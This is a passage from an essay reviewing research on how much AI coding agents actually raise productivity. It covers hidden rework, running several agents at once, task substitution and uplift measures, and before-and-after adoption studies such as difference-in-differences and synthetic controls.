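Researchers can look for later bug fixes by following public code after a project accepts it. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, took merged pull requests from popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025 and searched the next 30 days for fixes. A candidate fix was a later pull request with the "fix" label that changed at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers, and then a language model, judged whether each candidate repaired the earlier change. The model agreed with people about as well as the two researchers agreed with each other.

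Over the same period, 3.7% of agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is about 1.3 extra fixes per hundred pull requests, which would add less than two and a half minutes to the average pull request if each fix took three hours. Even if every candidate were a real fix, the difference would be about 6 per hundred and would add about 11 minutes.

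Later fixes could take more time than this. The search misses bugs that took longer than 30 days to surface and repairs made without a separate pull request, and a few bugs take far more than three hours to fix. Still, for work like this, later fixes probably reduce the saving less than failed sessions do.

Other researchers follow individual lines of code instead of pull requests. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines added to 182 projects over a year. People and agents later changed or deleted agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written ones, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for the agents' lines. The maintenance burden was roughly 6% heavier for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project merged without review. This is an association, but it fits the idea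 that teams that skip review have more bugs to fix later.

The 46% is less certain than it appears. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied Xia and Miller's design to different projects. They too found no significant difference in how soon lines were changed, but whether agent code drew more corrective changes depended on how they identified bug fixes. They also ran 88 versions of their own analysis, 22 of which compared human code with code from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 found that people changed Devin's code sooner. Only 3 did when it allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. These results give little support to the fear that projects soon discard agent code. Agent code probably gets modestly more bug fixes, but how many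 more is uncertain.

In a usage log, this rework can look like productivity. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent pull requests. Suppose a session takes 20 minutes to build a feature that would take 100 by hand, saving 80 minutes. The agent leaves a bug in it, and a week later a 15-minute session repairs it. A judge that reads the second transcript might estimate T0 at 60 minutes, which adds 45 minutes to the logged saving and brings the total to 125. If the developer wouldn't have made that mistake, the true saving is 100 − 35 = 65 minutes, 15 less than it would have been without the bug.

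Some of the extra work that follows a session isn't fixing code, because code can work and still be hard to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Warnings from static analysis (software that scans code for likely problems without running it) rose by 30%, and a measure of code complexity rose by 42%. The adopters wrote far more code for two months and then fell back to their old pace, but the warnings and complexity stayed high.

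Much of this is because projects with more code have more warnings. After He and colleagues controlled for project size and pace of development, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%. Complexity slows later work, but they estimated that it would have to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's boost. Added complexity alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the boost faded, and they suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much weaker than today's.

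This kind of slowdown would be almost invisible in a log. If tangled code makes every task in a project take 20% longer, it raises both T0 and T1 in later sessions by about the same proportion, so the time savings factor barely changes.

### Several agents at once

The missing time described so far mostly makes savings look too large, but T1 can also come out too long when people run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, employees at the 99th percentile of daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Over a ten-hour working day, 60 hours is equivalent to six agents running the whole time.

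Those 60 hours are agent running time, which is a poor measure of active human time. In an invented example, a developer starts three agents at 10:00, each on a task that would take an hour by hand. All three sessions end at 10:40, and each agent runs for 30 minutes. The developer spends 25 minutes attending to the agents and 15 answering email.

| What the analyst counts as T1 | Minutes | Time savings factor (T0 = 180 minutes) |
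|---|---|---|
| Length of the three sessions added up | 120 | 1.5 |
| Agent running time | 90 | 2.0 |
| Time on the clock | 40 | 4.5 |
| 10-minute windows with a typed message (three of the four) | 30 | 6.0 |
| Active human time | 25 | 7.2 |

The work is the same in every row. Adding up sessions counts the developer's minutes three times and makes the agents look almost useless. METR's 10-minute windows avoid this, but a developer who sends one short message every ten minutes can fill a day with them. METR's heaviest user averaged 11.3 hours of windows per active day, but may have spent much less time attending to agents. An analyst could at least recompute the result with 5-minute and 20-minute windows and report how much it changes.

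Double counting the output has the opposite effect and inflates the estimate. If the developer gives all three agents the same one-hour task and keeps the best answer, a judge that reads the transcripts one by one may credit 180 minutes of unassisted work instead of 60. The factor for active time is then 7.2 instead of the correct 2.4. Deng's prompt excludes work that the user rejects, but a developer who has chosen an answer may close the other windows without recording a rejection.

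Even a perfect record of active time isn't quite the cost of using an agent, because waiting isn't free unless people do something useful with it. A better measure is

human cost = active time + (1 − u) × waiting time,

where u is the share of the waiting time that the person puts to use. Take a 60-minute session with 20 active minutes and 40 of waiting, on a task that would take 90 minutes by hand. If the developer spends the wait watching the screen (u = 0), the factor is 1.5. If half of the wait goes to good use it is 2.25, and if all of it does, 4.5. A log contains no information about u. Long unattended runs should raise it, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that, in OpenAI's own data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed somebody to step in at least once. A person who may have to step in at any moment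 can't plan the afternoon around something else.

### Gains that logs also miss

Some of the effects that log-based estimates miss may be gains. Watanabe and colleagues found that Claude Code writes tests and documentation more often than people do, and both can shorten work months later. Rahman and colleagues found that lines from supervised agents such as Copilot and Codex were about a quarter less likely than human lines to be changed at any given moment when every pull request counted equally. The difference wasn't significant when every line counted equally, because a few huge pull requests then dominated. Code that lasts longer may need less upkeep, but it may also just be code that nobody uses.

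A developer who has had an agent explain an unfamiliar program will work faster in it next time, but the log will contain only a shorter T1 or no session at all. Agents can also slow later work, when a developer has to change code that an agent wrote and nobody read closely. Some help never reaches a coding log, such as a chatbot answer that settles a design in two minutes. Those two minutes belong in T1 if the question concerned a task in the log; otherwise, the log misses the whole saving.

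The reply I find hardest to dismiss is that work by hand has a ledger of its own, which is also mostly invisible. 

People also hit dead ends, abandon attempts and ship bugs without AI. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 2.3% of the human pull requests needed a fix within a month. An estimate from a judge that assumes an experienced engineer with full context probably includes few dead ends. Counting every failed attempt by the agent while assuming none in the work done by hand would understate the saving.

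On balance, logged savings for a single session are probably too high. The averages from Anthropic's 2025 study of chats, 84 minutes without AI and 17 with it, allow a rough estimate of the excess.

| What T1 includes | Minutes | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The chat only | 17 | 80% |
| 15 more minutes of checking and fixing | 32 | 62% |
| Starting over by hand after the third of chats that fail | 45 | 47% |
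| Both | 60 | 29% |

The 15-minute figure is invented, and the failure rate comes from Anthropic's later sample. The missing work would have to add 67 minutes to the average chat to cancel the saving, which is implausible, so it is more likely to shrink the average saving than to reverse it.

It is fairly safe to say that logs overstate the productivity gain for people who work with one agent at a time. Failed attempts, checking and hand repairs all reduce the real gain, and the gains that logs miss look smaller and slower to arrive. That conclusion is much less safe for people who run many agents, because an analyst can easily overstate their T1 by a factor of two or more. The size of the error will remain unknown for both groups until somebody measures the time people spend checking.

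## Are hours saved the same as value added?

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a web page that charts how the parts of a project depend on one another. The agent builds it in 30 minutes, and building it by hand would have taken 10 hours, so the time savings factor is 20. Even if both times are exactly right and the page never needs fixing, the developer hasn't gained nine and a half hours, because without the agent they would have skipped the chart and spent the 30 minutes on something else.

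Task substitution happens when people change which tasks they do because AI has made some of them quicker. Even with a perfect log of hours, an analyst can then misjudge productivity. The analyst has to choose whether to time the tasks people did before AI or the ones they do now.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In a note from May 2026, METR separates three measures of uplift.

- **Uplift on old tasks** covers the work a person would do in a typical day without AI. It is the time that work takes by hand divided by the time it takes with AI.
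- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same ratio for the work the person chooses once AI is available, including whatever they still do by hand.
- **Uplift in value** is how much more the whole day's output is worth, given that the person can rearrange the day.

The formulas come from Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a companion paper. Let h be the hours one unit of a task takes by hand and a the hours it takes once AI is available. Let x₀ be the number of units the person completes before AI and x₁ the number after, and let u measure the value of a day's work. Adding up over all tasks,

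uplift on old tasks = Σ h·x₀ / Σ a·x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ h·x₁ / Σ a·x₁

uplift in value = u(x₁) / u(x₀)

METR's first example is an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests, which take an hour apiece. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, so they still produce four documents but now finish eight pull requests instead of four. The original output takes 8 hours by hand and 6 with AI, an uplift of 33%. The new output would take 12 hours by hand and takes 8 with AI, an uplift of 50%.

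Measuring uplift in value requires a formula for value. METR uses the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which rewards a balance between the two. With this formula, value in METR's first example rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. In the second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI, so the engineer goes from finishing four documents and 0.8 of a pull request in a day to finishing four of each.

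| Measure | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |
| Uplift in a log of the pull requests alone | 100% | 400% |

The engineer's choices in the first example explain the order of the first three rows. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and done a third more of everything, which would have raised value by 33%. The engineer chose a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least as much. Before AI, the engineer could have worked on the new mix but would have finished only two-thirds of it in eight hours. The engineer preferred the old mix, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds of the new one, and value can't have risen by more than 50%.

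Economists know this result from measuring inflation, where prices take the place of hours and income takes the place of the working day. When some prices fall, the Laspeyres index, which uses last year's shopping basket, understates the shopper's gain because it ignores the switch to cheaper goods. The Paasche index, which uses this year's basket, overstates the gain. A. A. Konüs showed in the 1920s that the true change in the cost of living lies between the two.

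Hours saved can differ greatly from value added. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, imagines a way of turning lead into gold that cuts the price of gold by 99%. People who owned almost no gold gain almost nothing, measured by what they bought before the price fell. If they then spend 1% of their income on things made of gold, what they now buy would have cost about twice their income at the old price, so by that measure their income seems to have doubled.

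The ordering holds if doubling every output doubles the value of the day, people divide their time to get the most value, and they know how much AI speeds up each task. The last two conditions are doubtful in practice. METR points out that people act on the speedup they perceive, may use an agent today to learn it for tomorrow, and seldom have strong incentives to be as productive as they can. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down, but they thought it had made them faster.

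Mistakes like that can reverse the order, making the uplift on new tasks smaller than on old ones. If the engineer in the first example wrongly believed that AI also sped up documents and moved two hours to writing them, they would finish six documents and four pull requests that day. That work takes ten hours by hand and eight with AI, so the uplift is 25% on the new tasks, compared with 33% on the old ones.

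### What a log's time savings factor measures

A usage log covers tasks that people chose after they had AI, so the time savings factor calculated from it is a version of uplift on new tasks. It is more extreme because the log leaves out the new tasks that people still do by hand. For the engineer, a log of the pull requests gives a factor of 2 when the day's value has risen by a factor of 1.41, and a factor of 5 when it has risen by a factor of 2.24.

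An employer can add the missing hours, but the result depends on which day coding's share comes from. For the researcher who coded four times faster and gained nothing in meetings, the overall factor was 2.5 if coding filled half of the day with AI and 1.6 if it had filled half of the day before. Those are the uplifts on new and old tasks. With s as coding's share of the time and F as the speedup,

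uplift on old tasks = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/F), with s measured before AI

uplift on new tasks = (1 − s) + s·F, with s measured after AI

If coding took half of the day both before and after, then 2.5 and 1.6 describe the same person, and the gain in value is somewhere between them. Someone who measured the share at both times could say where, as Cunningham explains, because the change in the share reveals how readily extra coding replaces other work. The usual summary of this is the elasticity of substitution, ε, the same quantity as σ in METR's formula for Anthropic's researchers. It is near zero when people need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions and high when one can stand in for the other. If ε is the same at all speeds, the two shares s₀ (before) and s₁ (after) determine it:

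s₁/(1 − s₁) = s₀/(1 − s₀) · F^(ε − 1)

and the uplift in value is ((1 − s₀) + s₀·F^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1)). When ε is 1, this becomes F^s₀. For coding that took half of the day before AI and became four times faster, the formulas give these results.

| Coding's share of the day with AI | ε | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
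| 50% | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

In the top row, the person writes no more code relative to other work than before, and all three measures agree. In the bottom row, the person now spends most of the day coding, and the uplift on new tasks is much larger than the gain in value. An AI company's log does not record the share of the day spent coding before or after the person started using AI. An employer with calendars or time sheets from both periods could estimate these shares, although a single elasticity may not hold for a speedup this large.

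### Work that nobody would have done by hand

METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". The name comes from a comparison in Cunningham's draft, where AI makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota instead of making every car cheaper. Buyers who switch to the Cadillac are better off, but by less than the difference between the two old prices.

Cunningham and Whitfill measure the true gain from a task taking less time as the area under a demand curve. As a simple example, suppose the first dependency chart in a month is worth 4 hours of the developer's other work, the second 3 hours, the third 2 and the fourth 1. If each chart takes 10 hours by hand, the developer builds none. If each takes 30 minutes with an agent, the developer builds all four, which are worth 10 hours and take 2 hours to build, for a gain of 8 hours. The old-task measure gives a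 gain of zero, because the developer built no charts in the old month. The new-task measure gives 4 × 9.5 = 38 hours saved. If each chart took 100 hours by hand, the new-task figure would rise to 398 hours, but the true gain would still be 8.

Such work seems to be a large part of what people do with agents. In Anthropic's survey of its staff in August 2025, people estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise, such as interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, and exploratory work that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. Anthropic also found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed "papercuts", small annoyances that people say they usually put off. The survey also fits task substitution because people reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more output in nearly every category of work. If they had only done their old tasks faster,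 they would have reported the same output in less time.

METR (2026) found a higher share in the February transcript study, but the sample was only eight pull requests, labelled by one staff member, who judged that 3.5 of them wouldn't have been done without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time the eight would have taken without AI.

The share of work that people would not have done by hand can set limits on the gain in value. Suppose someone spends 100 logged minutes with AI on work that would have taken 500 minutes by hand, and 47% of that work, or 235 minutes by hand, is work they would not have done without AI. If the agent sped everything up equally, this extra work took about 47 minutes. The person chose to spend that time on it, so it should be worth at least 47 minutes of ordinary work. It is worth less than 235 minutes, or the person would have done it by hand. The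 time savings factor of 5 therefore corresponds to a gain in value between 3.1 and 5 on the logged work. This assumes that people choose sensibly and can tell which tasks they would have skipped, which is hard to judge.

Work that takes little time with AI can still be valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April, which cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so it makes little sense to count four years as saved, but customers who now see far fewer errors may well value the fixes highly. The time a task would take without AI sets an upper limit only on its value to the person doing it, who may not consider the benefit to customers when deciding whether to do it.

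### Asking people about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. On speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. On value, it asked three questions: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first value question is close to a definition of uplift in value that Cunningham and Whitfill use when value has no natural unit: the time it would take to reach the same value by hand, divided by the time it takes with AI.

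The median answer was a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times. The theory predicts that value will rise less than speed, but METR was surprised that the gap wasn't wider. In its example, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even with no speedup on anything else, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI. That is a 3.9-fold gain in speed, though the website may hardly matter to the academic's research.

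On one value question in METR's survey, respondents put their gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. These answers have weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual views on it. Answers to the question about months and the question about fractions should have been reciprocals of each other, but they weren't. METR's own staff, who know its research on how people overestimate their gains, reported the lowest value of any group.

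METR also examined seven people who reported tenfold gains or more on at least two value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but most of the value of faster work goes to the employer, so the amount an employee would give up is a poor measure of that value.

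I trust the ordering of speed and value here more than either number. An analyst couldn't use the ratio between the two medians as a conversion rate for a log, because the survey respondents had no measured speedup to compare it with.

### From tasks to the whole economy

Task substitution matters more when analysts add up savings across an economy. Tamkin and McCrory's figure for Anthropic, an extra 1.8% a year of US labor productivity growth, rests on Hulten's theorem. By this theorem, a small productivity improvement in one activity raises total output by the size of the improvement times that activity's share of costs. METR restates the calculation in one line. Claude is in regular use for tasks that account for about 11% of US wages, and an 80% saving makes those tasks five times faster, so the total gain is

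0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 17%,

which comes to roughly 1.8% a year over ten years.

Because a fivefold speedup is not small, using the logarithm requires an assumption about substitution. The logarithm is right if people keep spending the same share of their time on the faster tasks (ε = 1). With the same 11% and factor of 5, the uplift on old tasks would be only 10%. The uplift on new tasks would be 44% if the share stayed at 11%. The 17% lies between these figures because of the assumed elasticity, about which the chat data contain no evidence.

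Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index varied ε, a measure of how easily tasks within an occupation replace one another. When ε is 0.5, slow tasks hold back the rest of the job, and the estimated productivity gain falls from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9. Discounting for failed tasks as well lowers it to 0.8 on the chat service and 0.6 on the API. When ε is 1.5, workers can shift toward what AI does quickly, and the gain rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

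The total is even more sensitive to which tasks count as sped up. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in its million conversations. With a cutoff of 15, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year. Anthropic chose the higher cutoff because it reproduced the earlier result, so the second estimate of 1.8 points doesn't independently support the first.

All these versions apply the logged speedup to a whole O*NET entry, which overstates the gain if people give AI only the tasks it does best. METR's main objection is that people can also change what they do within an entry without changing how long they spend on it. An estimate based on the tasks of existing occupations should be a lower bound, like any old-task measure, but METR thinks these changes make it more likely to be too high than too low.

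Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on an entry that covers reports and memos. With an agent, the worker still spends ten hours on it, but two of them go to one-page summaries for individual clients, which the agent makes five times faster to write. The log shows a fivefold speedup for the entry, and the method applies it to all ten hours. The summaries are worth at least the two hours of ordinary reports the worker gave up to write them. They are worth less than the ten hours they would have taken by hand, because the worker never wrote them before having the agent. The week's output on the entry has therefore grown from 10 hours' worth to between 10 and 18. If the entry is a tenth of the job, the method estimates a 16% gain for the job, when the real gain is at most 6%.

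According to METR, this error has no limit. With enough substitution within the categories, a log could show any speedup while the gain in value stayed close to zero. Nobody has measured how much substitution occurs, but Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that it may partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times more productive while growth in national output remains modest.

### Does eight times as much code mean twice as much research?

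Counting finished work removes the need for a model judge, but task substitution can still distort the result. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In the July note, Kwa works back from this count and still concludes that coding agents more than double what Anthropic's researchers get done.

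The argument uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which output is a product of inputs raised to powers. If C is the amount of code, N the amount of everything else a researcher does, and β the share of time that went to coding before AI, then

research output = C^β × N^(1 − β).

If AI doesn't help with the other work, N stays the same, and an eightfold rise in C multiplies research output by 8^β. Kwa takes β to be one half, about the median of the values people suggested when asked, and gets √8, or about 2.8. The multiplier would be 2 if β were one third and about 1.7 if it were one quarter.

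Kwa acknowledges that eight times as many lines may not be eight times as much useful code. Agents may need more lines than a person for the same function. They also make it easy to write code that few people need. Kwa's examples from METR include a web interface for long-running agents and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. People may also write more code because agents have made it fun, which would break the assumption that they divide their time well.

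Kwa then tries a model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. Also adjusting for padding, at the rate METR's 2025 trial suggested, reduces the eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that padding explains much of the recent growth. Agents already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models that raised it to 8 times don't seem much wordier.

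Nate Rush of METR, who also worked on its 2025 trial, thinks a doubling is plausible but objects to concluding so much from one metric. Rush suggests that if agents write 1.5 times as many lines as needed, and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The result of the simple formula depends heavily on the size of this increase and on β.

| Real increase in useful code | Coding was 1/4 of the time | 1/3 | 1/2 |
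|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 4.4 times | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. A figure below 2 would require large corrections or a smaller β, and the table suggests that either is plausible. The calculation may also understate the gain, because it assumes that AI doesn't speed up the half of the job that isn't coding. If AI made that half 1.3 times faster, the result would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

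Anthropic's own two figures are far apart. In the March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with the model Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. The question was about projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. But in the model's April 2026 system card, a safety report, Anthropic estimated the effect on its overall pace of progress at less than a doubling.

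Part of the difference is that AI research also needs computing power to test ideas, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. Kwa uses an approximation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to researcher output raised to the power 0.55. Under this approximation, a 2.8× uplift in researcher output speeds up progress 1.8×, so Kwa's estimate and Anthropic's "below 2×" are compatible.

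Anthropic's own estimate implies a much smaller power. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one it observed, or about 40-fold. If that's right, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress only 1.3 times. With Greenblatt's 0.55, the same uplift would more than double the pace. Kwa notes that Anthropic hasn't published how it got this figure, so outsiders can't tell which power is closer to the truth.

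The system card also has some evidence about value that doesn't depend on a formula. In their first weeks using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

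## Do before-and-after comparisons of adopters do better?

An analyst can count what people finish before and after they start using an agent, which avoids estimating how long each session's work would have taken without AI. The count includes work done without the agent. It also reflects failed sessions and much of the later rework, because both take hours people would otherwise have spent finishing something else. The measured uplift in output depends heavily on whether the analyst counts lines of code or working software.

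The simplest before-and-after studies compare people only with their own past. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude raised their productivity by 50%, two to three times the gain they recalled for a year earlier. But over any year a company also hires people, finishes products and changes what it works on, and staff can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the tool by memory.

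### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Difference-in-differences uses the change in output among people who haven't adopted a tool to estimate how much the adopters' output would have changed without it. For example, if one team starts using agents in March and another doesn't, the second team's change in output from before March to after is used to estimate how much the first team's output would have changed without agents.

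| | Pull requests a month before March | After March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that adopts | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Team that doesn't | 30 | 36 | +6 |

The estimated effect is 20 − 6 = 14 pull requests a month. The teams don't have to start at the same level, because a permanent difference between them, such as size or skill, cancels out when the analyst compares each team with itself. Matching finished tasks can't cancel out such differences, since each task happens only once.

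The method needs parallel trends, meaning that without the agent the adopters' output would have changed by as much as the other team's did. If the adopters would have gained 12 pull requests without the agent, the true effect is 8, and the estimate of 14 is 6 too high. Like T0, the adopters' change without the agent is a counterfactual, so nobody observes it.

The estimate also depends on whether we compare growth as a number of pull requests or as a percentage. If both teams would have grown by the same number of pull requests without agents, the adopters would have reached 46, and agents raised their output by 30%. If both would have grown by the same percentage, the adopters would have reached 48, and the gain is 25%. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right.

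An event study does the same subtraction week by week, with the adopters lined up by their own adoption dates. It estimates the gap between them and the comparison group in each week before and after adoption. If the gap was already widening before adoption, the adopters were probably on a different trend. A steady gap before adoption makes the parallel-trends assumption more believable.

Adoption is usually staggered, with some firms starting months before others, so an analyst has to decide which firms to compare. Suppose three firms would each merge 100 pull requests a month without agents, and agents raise that to 110 a month in a firm's first six months of use and 130 in the next six.

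| | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, adopts in January | 110 | 130 |
| Firm B, adopts in July | 100 | 110 |
| Firm C, never adopts | 100 | 100 |

Comparing firm B's change with that of firm C, which hasn't adopted agents yet, gives the right answer, 10. Comparing it with that of firm A, which had already adopted them and whose gains were still growing, gives 10 − 20 = −10, so agents seem to lower output. A standard regression with one term for each firm and one for each month mixes both kinds of comparison. Comparing adopters only with firms that haven't adopted yet avoids the problem. The problem matters in practice for coding agents because their effects have grown as the models improved.

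### When a busy project starts

A developer who begins a new project on Monday may install an agent the same day. Commits would have jumped that week even without the agent, but the weeks before look flat because the project didn't exist yet. An event-study chart can therefore show no trend before adoption even when the estimate of the agent's effect is badly biased.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) address this problem with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They date the adoption of each tool from the traces it leaves. For Claude Code, they use the date a developer first saves a file of standing instructions for the agent. For OpenAI's Codex, they use the date of the first pull request with the label that Codex adds to its work. For GitHub Copilot, they take the date from Microsoft's internal records.

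Each adopter has a matched partner who never adopted the tool, had a similar number of commits in the preceding weeks, and opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Requiring that pull request means that both people were actively working. Using the year before avoids partners who were secretly using agents and partners who were losing interest in coding while the adopters weren't.

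Comparing adopters with partners from a whole year earlier cancels out seasonal changes. But anything else that made developers' output grow faster in late 2025 than in late 2024, such as better chatbots, counts as an effect of the agent.

Demirer and colleagues then ran the same analysis on two tools that contain no AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine.

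| Tool adopted | Rise in commits in the first week | Rise in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Pro | 137% | 14% (treated as no effect) |
| Docker | 413% | 23% |
| Copilot autocomplete, 2022 | 87% | 36% |
| Interactive coding agents, 2025 | 259% | 109% |

The first-week jumps for GitHub Pro and Docker are very strong evidence that people pick up tools during busy spells, since a subscription can't more than double anyone's output. Most of the jump fades within about five weeks, so Demirer and colleagues prefer their estimates for weeks 21 to 30. They treat Docker's 23% as the most that busy spells could still add by then, since Docker may itself help people work faster. Subtracting that would leave most of the 109% for interactive agents. Busy spells could account for more than half of the 36% for autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, although earlier field experiments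 found a 26% gain.

The 109% is also an average of each person's percentage change, so a developer with one commit every two weeks counts as much as one with twenty a week. Commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting the four groups by their earlier output gives a rise of about 70% in total commits.

Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect declined and then levelled off through the summer and autumn of 2025. It rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November. Demirer and colleagues read this as a sign that the gains grow over time more because models improve than because users gain practice.

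### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Demirer and colleagues checked public traces against GitHub's internal records and found that the traces had identified only 24% of the people using Copilot's autonomous agent. An employer, by contrast, can see every employee who uses an agent. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company made Claude Code and Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, widely available in early 2026.

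They took engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5 and built a synthetic control, a close relative of difference-in-differences. They fitted a statistical model to the 461 days before the rollout, relating the adopters' merged pull requests to those of ten groups of engineers who never used the tools. They then used the ten groups' output over the next 115 days to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

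The gain lasted all four months, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, with overlapping intervals. He and colleagues found that the boost from Cursor faded after two months, but they studied older tools. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent to older AI tools. The total gain from AI could be larger.

The synthetic control assumes that, without the tools, the adopters' output would have kept moving with that of the other engineers as it had before. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested this by pretending that the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025. They estimated an effect of −1.1%, with an interval that includes zero, so they found no sign that the adopters were already pulling ahead in the autumn. The test can't detect a gain from a project that began in January, when the engineers chose to try the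 tools. Anyone on leave during the week of adoption was also left out of the adopting group, but a missed week explains little of a gain that lasted until the end of April.

Among engineers offered only Copilot CLI, the odds of trying it in a given week were more than three times as high if over a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager already used it. If people start because a colleague showed them the tool, their start date depends less on their own workload. But colleagues also share deadlines, so a product launch could raise both adoption and pull requests across a group.

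In a second analysis, the Microsoft researchers compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use. This comparison removes lasting differences between people, but engineers still choose when to use the tools. Someone on holiday uses no agent and merges almost nothing, and the analysis doesn't hold working hours constant, unlike the earlier Microsoft study by Heilman and colleagues. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the pattern an association.

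The researchers also found a larger gain for Copilot CLI than for Claude Code (25% versus 11% in weeks with any use). They can't explain the difference, but the two tools reached different parts of the company, so the engineers and their work may differ. The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

### Whole firms instead of individuals

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compare firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all, using the date on which the whole firm adopted it. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software combines a firm's GitHub activity, project tickets, calendars, staff records and AI use. The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026.

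Chen and Stratton defend the parallel-trends assumption by pointing out that companies buy software slowly. A firm has to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small pilot, and they argue that the time this takes has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. The argument is good for the exact month of adoption but weaker for the decision to start buying, which a firm may make just after winning a large customer. Even then, months of paperwork make it less likely that the agents arrive during the busy spell.

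| Outcome | Effect of AI assistants | Effect of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% (not significant) | 30% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5% (not significant) | 23% |
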